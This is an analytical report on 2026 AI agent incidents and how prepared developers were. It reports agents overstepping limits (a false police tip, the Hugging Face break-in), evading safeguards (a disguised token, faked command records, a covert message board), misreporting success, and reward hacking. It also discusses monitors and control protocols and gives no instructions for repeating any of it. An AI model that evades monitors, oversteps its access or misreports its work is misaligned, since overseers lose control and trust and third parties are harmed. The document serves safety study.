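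*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. About 2 per cent of the sessions contained a severe case of evading oversight, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. Some agents added code to a program's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce's own work, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

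Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups Claude's unintended actions on other people's websites into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, got around a token or a fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal.

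In the best-documented case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form to say that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The website's spam filter prevented the harm, rather than any safeguard of Anthropic's. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

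Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that blocks its task instead of stopping. This fits the evaded fee well but the police tip less well, because the task, as Fortune describes it, invited the model to act on whatever page came up. The exercise's designers apparently did not consider which pages might come up, a much more ordinary mistake than building a model that breaks rules.

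Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not disclose the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the behaviour occurs once in a hundred tasks or once in a million. Most of the cases came from a review that Anthropic began in July to look for something more serious. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had done anything similar. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs, in which Claude had reached the open internet.

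In those incidents the researchers had asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack exercise, so it was at least attempting the kind of task it had been given. Anthropic later changed the record of one incident to include stronger signs that it was happening in the real world. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still attacked. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The October cases were much milder, but some came from ordinary tasks such as filling in forms, so Anthropic's assessment offers no reassurance about them.

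### Anthropic's response and the limits of testing

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard that the company had already built by the end of August, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the software runs it, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not stop another police tip, since that task involved visiting real pages. In October Anthropic said that newer monitoring had blocked every case in its report. Blocking cases that the designers already know about is an easy test for a monitor. Anthropic did not rely on that result and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that the monitoring works reliably. It is also changing Claude's training.

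The table dates the risks of agents. First use means use by the public, including limited trials.

| Risk as worded | Warning date | First use | Readiness date | Lead time | Readiness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed or hidden text overrides a model's instructions | September 2022 | ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | None by February 2026 | 6 months | At least 35 months |
| Text on a page the agent reads overrides its instructions | February 2023 | ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | None by February 2026 | 1 month | At least 35 months |
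| An agent misuses web forms with no attacker present | December 2021 | Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | None confirmed by October 2026 | 34 months | At least 24 months |

The last row has by far the longest lead time, and its warning came from OpenAI researchers who had built a web agent. They also said that the burden of proof should rise "even at train time", and Anthropic found its problem at roughly that stage almost five years later. The first two rows are unfair to the companies if a "working safeguard" may let some attacks through, as most computer security does.

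Cutting off internet access in Anthropic's tests protects strangers, but it also makes the tests less like real use. How much this matters is uncertain, because agents can behave differently in tests for other reasons. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

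The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially, and a false description moved the score in the opposite direction from a true one. A bad result may therefore mean only that the model misunderstood the test, while a model that guesses the purpose correctly may look safer than it is. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, which requires monitoring agents after release.

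## OpenAI's long-running research models in 2026

Testing an agent can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a safety process that starts when a company prepares a product would have started too late.

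### Training models to persist and cooperate

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when something blocked a task. OpenAI trained newer ones to keep working for hours, days or even weeks, because hard problems are seldom solved on the first attempt. It also trained them to divide a task among a few subagents, which a model launches and exchanges information with through a tool that OpenAI provides.

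By 2026 developers knew that models often do better when they think longer, so this bet was less of a long shot than GPT-3 or the first reasoning models. But on 20 May OpenAI announced a result that showed the approach's power and contradicted what specialists believed. An internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946.

The conjecture concerns n points on a flat surface and the number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square make four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side make five. If U(n) is the largest possible number of pairs, mathematicians had proved that for large n

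n^(1 + c/log log n) ≤ U(n) ≤ C · n^(4/3)

where c and C are constants. On the left, the term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the true exponent also approaches 1. The model found arrangements of ever more points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, so the exponent does not approach 1.

Nine outside mathematicians published a check of the proof the same day. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026). Noga Alon says in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that probably every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. OpenAI's first success therefore came no later than 20 May.

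### What went wrong when staff used the model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the company let some of its staff use the model that had disproved the conjecture, and that the model misbehaved in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not covered.

In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, a step where earlier models had given up, and then submitted its results to GitHub. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although OpenAI quickly closed the submission, other contestants had already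 seen it, and several later records built on it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login token. The model disguised the token and tried again, telling the user that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking one action at a time does not work for long tasks, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

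OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. Its models had been forgetting instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to check. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI restored limited access. By 20 July, the model had been back in use for several weeks without seriously evading a safeguard.

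The replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the same failures. OpenAI rated every action the monitor missed as low severity, including one in which the model tried, without a good reason, to log in to other employees' computing resources. OpenAI does not give the date of the pause or the number of incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate a readiness gap. Still, the company found these problems while only a few of its own staff were using the model.

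The new safeguards covered staff who used the model for their work, but not hacking tests. OpenAI discovered what its models had done in one of these tests on the day it published this account.

### From the first sighting to the shutdown

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the model behind most of the break-in "Internal Model 1". OpenAI does not say whether the same model disproved Erdős's conjecture, so the two accounts may be about different models.

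The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone and without internet access, but the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The table gives the main dates and decisions, mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

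| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model in training use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet | Leaders who handled the July incident still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
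| 5 July | A second alert led responders to an internal service that agents had taken over | It took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | It restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The next day it asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert revealed agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems | It began to stop ExploitGym |
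| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |
| 25 July | | It stopped all training and use of the model |

The break-in began about 46 days after the late-May sighting, 14 days after the 27 June alert and 4 days after OpenAI restarted the tests. OpenAI then took 9 days to link the break-in to its own models and 5 more to halt the main one completely, although it had stopped most work with that model family by 23 July. The halt came about 60 days after the first sighting.

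Before the break-in, three groups at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem. The internal team knew about the messages and the internet access, the on-call staff knew ExploitGym was involved, and the responders of 5 July knew agents had taken over a service. The responders repaired the service, which also erased the message board, but this could not undo what the model had learned by training while the board and the internet access were available. On 8 July, the day after the restart, agents were online again and had built a new board.

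OpenAI reports that agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by locking the agents out. OpenAI began investigating only after an alert about activity inside its own systems. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found traces of an OpenAI server.

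### Why the models did it, according to OpenAI

OpenAI searched the model's training records and found that the model had earned rewards for breaking rules. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the test system kept the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to set the time of a social media post, but its tools couldn't do this, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. This kind of behaviour became more common over part of one training run.

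The simple version of reinforcement learning that explains reasoning models also shows how this can happen. Suppose 16 agents attempt a task that has no permitted solution. Fifteen fail and get a reward of 0, while one cheats and gets 1. The average reward is 1/16, so the cheat has an advantage of about +0.94 and each honest failure about −0.06. Training makes every step of the successful cheat more likely and giving up slightly less likely.

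Many ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (93/198 divided by 7/700).

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can use. Larger budgets make a test more informative but also give a model more time to misbehave, so a developer who raises the budget also needs to strengthen the test environment.

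OpenAI attributes the message board to training its models to cooperate. Models had learned that working with other agents was useful, and in rare cases they did so during training through channels OpenAI had not provided. They also trusted each other too readily. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. The mistake resembles prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another agent. A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

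The test lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI left some out deliberately, because a classifier that blocks hacking would have made it impossible to measure how well the model hacks. But it also left out the monitors that read a model's reasoning, which it was already using on most of its internal programming agents and many of its training runs. Monitors that only alert people need not lower a model's score, so OpenAI could have used them and still measured the model's full ability.

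OpenAI later found that the instructions and software from its products could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both results may overstate how well these safeguards work, because OpenAI knew by then what to look for. The claim about the monitor is still plausible, since the agents described their plans openly in their reasoning.

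OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But it also found that training had encouraged both the rule-breaking and the unauthorised messages, which makes the combination look less rare. OpenAI had also published an early warning in its September 2024 report on o1, which described how o1-preview got through a broken hacking exercise by exploiting the test system.

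### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate, and they spent six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

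METR and OpenAI at first described the motive for the attack on Hugging Face differently. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret text for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

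OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had calculated and received full marks. OpenAI accepts in its August article that the agents gained nothing from the attack, though its technical report still describes an attempt to steal solutions.

How to prevent this behavior depends on the models' motive. OpenAI could hide the answers better if the models were trying to find them. But if METR is right, that would have changed little, because the agents already had the answers and were trying to deceive whatever would grade them. This is close to the reward-seeking that researchers had found in OpenAI's o3, except that here the models were wrong about what the grader would reward.

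Some agents learned to deceive by faking the record of a command, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found such fakes in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small trials. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents sought volunteers among those that believed they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose. A test that runs one agent at a time would not show any of this behaviour.

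METR also reports that ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, but OpenAI's models had failed to answer only 198. If the estimate is right, the models had already answered at least 71 tasks in some other way, perhaps through a different flaw or by cheating. Those scores suggested that the test rewarded something other than the intended skill.

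The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which weakens their evidence because it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information. The investigators agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI had responded. They could therefore show what the agents did, but the explanations from training and the account of the missed warnings come from OpenAI alone. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admits that it considered the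 risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators while drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

LessWrong readers discussed these limits under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One thought the method would fail "catastrophically" in a more serious case. Another agreed the restrictions were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators come back twice for more data.

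### Outside criticism

Much of the early criticism was about secrecy. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating. Two days later Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency". He also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after its first announcement. The report gave much of the detail critics had wanted about the attack, but less about why staff had let the tests continue.

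The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected to the tone of OpenAI's July announcement, which praised the models' abilities while admitting what they had done. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His criticism applies less to the August report, in which OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

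### The halt in training and Astra's delay

After discovering the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running programs or using tools with internet access in its research systems, then let work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

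Concern about hacking also added to the delay. On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next major model, and said it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In July, safety experts had argued that the Hugging Face incident showed a critical level of ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

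OpenAI says Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to its technical report, a different internal model from Astra's family gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This incident is good evidence of what a model closely related to Astra could do. However, developers shape much of a model's behaviour in the later stages of training, and those stages differed between the two models, so the incident is weak evidence of how Astra would behave.

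Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its announcement, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, the rule covers all tool use. OpenAI expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a considerable overhead for a research project that may fail, but it would have been small compared with two weeks of halted training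 and a suspended major run.

First use is a poor reference point here because the model caused the damage during a test. Counted from 11 July instead, the o1 report's warning came 22 months earlier. OpenAI had announced the new monitoring by 18 August, so the readiness gap is at most 38 days if the monitoring works.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. She argued that its length matters less than whether a company takes "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. In *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Axios doubted that market pressure would allow this and noted that several leaders of OpenAI's safety work had recently left.

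OpenAI began releasing Astra in stages on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), 27 days after announcing the slowdown. At the end of the month, it reportedly cancelled the release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model behaved deceptively and did not meet the company's safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing the *New York Times*). If the report is right, OpenAI now applies a standard of behaviour that can stop a release, which it lacked when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

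## Bets that have not yet succeeded

If OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, it was able to because it knew how to test a language model. Testers can give such a model tasks, read at least some of its reasoning and assume that customers will use the same weights. Several research projects would undermine this approach if they succeeded. Nobody knows yet whether they will, so they are a fairer test of preparation than GPT-3 or o1, where hindsight makes the early warnings look more convincing.

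### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A language model calculates with vectors (lists of numbers) and converts the result into a token at the end of each step. The smallest version of GPT-2 ends a step with a vector of 768 numbers, turns it into a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens and picks one, which becomes the next input. In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, proposed leaving out the conversion while the model reasons. Their method is called Coconut, from "chain of continuous thought":

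- ordinary reasoning: next input = the vector that stands for the chosen token
- Coconut: next input = the vector that the network has just calculated

One choice among 50,000 tokens carries at most 15.6 bits of information. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers can hold 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as much, though a network uses only part of that capacity.

Hao and colleagues started with written solutions and trained GPT-2 to replace the first step with vectors, then the first two, and so on. On a logic puzzle that requires a search through many relations, the model scored 97 per cent with vectors and 77.5 per cent with written reasoning, and it needed less than a third as many tokens with vectors. On school mathematics, written reasoning did better, scoring 42.9 per cent against 34.1 per cent for vectors.

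In one of the maths problems, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model must find his weekly distance. When the researchers converted Coconut's first vector into tokens, the likely ones included "180" and "9". These are 3 × 60 and 3 × 3, the first steps of two different routes to the answer. The vector seemed to hold both routes, whereas a written solution has to follow one.

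In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a larger successor, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats some of its layers before it writes each word. The user chooses how many times. Its results on reasoning benchmarks improved with more repeats, up to the point where it used as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters. Coconut is slow to train because the computer has to finish each vector before it can start the next, whereas an ordinary model can learn from all the words of a text at once.

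A model that feeds vectors back to itself can carry intermediate results forward without writing them down. If this approach succeeds, it would undermine Anthropic's argument that a model can't easily leave a long plan out of its written reasoning. Developers may lose much of that written reasoning even sooner, because OpenAI found that more modest design changes have a similar effect.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (July 2025) named this kind of design as one of the threats to readable reasoning. If a developer ran OpenAI's monitorability tests before and after such a change, they could measure the loss but not reverse it. Tools that examine a network's internal activity could still be used, and the "180" and "9" are encouraging. However, they come from a very small model that had learned from written solutions, and a large model that had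 never needed words for its reasoning might be much harder to translate.

### Models that keep learning after release

An ordinary model's weights stay fixed after release. The model can use a document in its context window, but it loses access to the document when the conversation ends. Continual learning would let a model change its weights as it works. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task makes a network worse at old ones. Goemans and colleagues give this as the reason current language models are largely static.

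Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new. In August 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the accuracy of networks trained on a long sequence of image-recognition tasks fell from 89 per cent on early tasks to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear network achieves. Their remedy, continual backprop, keeps replacing a few of the network's least useful units with new random ones. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton now considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. He may be right, but the *Nature* experiments mainly concerned the failure to learn new things rather than forgetting.

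A limited form of continual learning was in use by September 2025. The coding tool Cursor was retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on whether users accepted its suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next one took up to two hours. At two hours per version, Cursor could produce 168 versions in two weeks, the time METR had to test OpenAI's first reasoning models. Cursor's model does a narrow job, so METR doesn't need to test each version. A general agent that changed as fast would need such testing, and if every customer's copy learned separately, there would be no single model to test.

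Goemans and colleagues describe two ways in which a safe model could become unsafe. A malicious user could feed it harmful data, or it could accidentally unlearn its safety training while learning something else. A crude example of the first came in March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it about 16 hours later because users had got it to post racist messages. Some of the messages only repeated what users told it to say, so Tay is imperfect evidence about learning, but it was still a public warning more than ten years ago.

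Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring models after release, and admit that much depends on how developers implement continual learning. A developer would also need to repeat its safety tests at intervals and keep dated copies of the weights. OpenAI used such a copy to undo the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but restoring an old copy of a continual learner would also erase everything useful it had learned since, and customers who had spent months training it would object.

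### Agents that learn mainly from experience

Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, has started a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people. Sequoia Capital reports that they call synthetic training data "a big mistake" and that Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Sutton does not consider any of this radical. He thinks all learning is continual and finds it odd that the field needs a special term for continual learning.

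The best precedent is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without human games. It started with random moves, and after three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go suits this method because a computer can simulate it perfectly and every game has a clear result. OpenAI's Universe had neither advantage when its agents used ordinary websites, and they learned little.

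Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world is therefore always an approximation that it has to keep correcting. If they are right, a developer cannot finish training the agent in a sealed environment and then release it. The agent has to interact with the real world to learn, so the training itself could do harm. Nakano and colleagues' warning about web access during training would then apply for nearly as long as the agent runs.

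A second assumption, that the model first learned from human text, would also fail. The drift penalty in RLHF keeps a model close to that starting point. An agent trained mainly on experience would not start there, so its concepts might not match any human words, and the penalty would have no model that learned from human text to keep it close to.

Sutton has acknowledged some of this. In April 2025 he and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, wrote that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human data might make AI harder to interpret. They also saw advantages, since such an agent could detect that people were unhappy and change its behaviour, and developers could correct its reward gradually. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied the same month that they had not solved the problem of what to reward. An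 agent rewarded for people's approval can get it by deceiving them, as OpenAI's simulated robot hand did.

Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. A single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts. Success would weaken any safeguard that relies on powerful AI needing a data centre. It would also make laws based on the number of training operations hard to apply, because the training run of an agent that learns continually never ends. But 20 watts is still only a goal, so it would be premature for a regulator to rewrite the law for it.

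### Safe Superintelligence and gradual release

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month. The founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). SSI would not sell anything until it had a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying that the superintelligence would be safe in the sense of nuclear safety, not in the sense of content moderation at internet companies.

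In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, since more data and chips were sure to give them something. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he expected a return to research, this time with big computers. If he is right, companies will have to make many more bets that are unlikely to succeed.

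Sutskever also expected existing methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Six months later, OpenAI's language model disproved Erdős's conjecture, so those methods had not petered out yet.

In the interview he said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", because people cannot imagine a powerful system until they see one. He added, with some hedging, that this might affect SSI's plans. He still saw merit in going straight to superintelligence, because a company that sells products has to make difficult compromises. But he said that even if SSI did so, it would release its system gradually, and the only question was what to release first.

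Patel also argued for gradual release on the grounds that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He could think of no technology that engineers had made safe mainly by thinking about it in advance. Sutskever's description of SSI's product fits this argument: something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager and ignorant, that would learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Patel pointed out that if many copies learned different jobs and then pooled what they knew, the result could be a superintelligence that nobody had tested at that level of ability. A cautious first release would therefore show little about whether such a system is safe, because it would gain the abilities that matter later.

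Outsiders have almost nothing to judge SSI by. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). That month SSI announced an investment from Nvidia and access to new chips that would increase its compute tenfold. The announcement quoted Sutskever as saying "We have research that is worthy of scaling up" and still described SSI as a "straight-shot" laboratory (NVIDIA, 2026).

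That August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that an investor had said SSI's first model would appear within days, and that some speculated it could update its weights while reading a document. As of 26 November SSI had released nothing, and FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) gave a 40 per cent chance that it would still have released nothing by the end of 2028.

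Sutskever's remark in July may be the closest thing to a public date for SSI's first success. It is weak evidence, because he was announcing an investment and Nvidia was selling him the chips. But Nvidia got a rare look at the research before it invested, so SSI can show its work to outsiders when it has a reason to, and it could give safety testers the same access.

Sutskever told Patel that AI makes so many mistakes that it does not yet feel powerful to the people who build it. He predicted that once it does feel powerful, all the companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety. His prediction implies that most of the safety preparation for any unlikely bet will come after it succeeds.

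### Byrnes's argument for a sudden jump

SSI's research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", Sutskever said in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Byrnes thinks a brain-like method is exactly what safety researchers should worry about. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a version of an old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within months or less, using very little compute. "Foom" is slang for that jump, and "doom" for what may follow. His argument goes roughly as follows:

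1. Human intelligence depends mainly on one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and it works in much the same way throughout.
2. This algorithm differs from language models and is more powerful.
3. Nobody knows how it works yet, but someone will eventually work it out or invent something similar.
4. A computer will need surprisingly little processing power to run and train it.
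5. Very little research will separate a version that looks irrelevant from one that outthinks people, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years.
6. Safety methods for language models will mostly not work on it.

Sutskever supplied some evidence for the first two premises, though he was making his own case. Children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual brain regions in the remaining half, which suggests the cortex is flexible. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain good eyesight and balance, but it cannot have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, so Sutskever suspects people simply have a better way of learning.

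The claim about 0 to 30 person-years matters most for preparation. Byrnes bases it on a difference from language models, which imitate people. Even a poor imitation of human writing is useful, so companies sold weak models and the public watched them improve. A system that works everything out for itself is of little use until it understands a great deal, and by then it may be close to surpassing its makers. SSI has more than 50 employees, according to Globes. Fifty people would do 30 person-years of work in about seven months, so Byrnes's range would give them between zero and seven months. OpenAI had roughly seven months between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it.

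Byrnes is pessimistic about existing safety methods for the same reason. He expects a brain-like system to choose whatever it predicts will bring reward, instead of taking most of its behaviour from human examples. He thinks it would be indifferent to people and deceive them when that helped, unless somebody invents a way to give it better motives.

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) repeated the first premises on 4 December with only minor updates, after a year of rapid progress in language models. This is consistent, because progress in one method is little evidence of whether a better one exists. His view is also hard to refute, because he predicts that the new method will look irrelevant until shortly before it succeeds, so the lack of early signs cannot count against it.

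### Replies to Byrnes

Byrnes responds to the common objection that somebody would already have found a much better method, given how much money it would earn. He concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but gives examples of simple ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. Unlike AI companies, suitcase manufacturers did not have thousands of well-paid researchers looking for the next idea, though Sutskever would say that most AI researchers have been looking in the same place.

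A rough calculation supports Byrnes on compute. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match the human brain, with a plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so the total is about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Sutskever's examples also support Byrnes. No experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips from 2017.

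But this is the compute that a finished design would need. The first working version of an idea is usually wasteful, and it comes after many failed experiments that also use compute. If the first brain-like system were a thousand times less efficient than a brain, it would need 10^27 operations, a hundred times the EU threshold, and few companies could afford that. Patel also pointed out that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. SSI's conduct supports him. In November 2025 Sutskever said that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas, and eight months later it was buying ten times as much to scale them up. A purchase of that size is hard to hide, so regulators could treat it as a signal to ask questions before the large training run begins.

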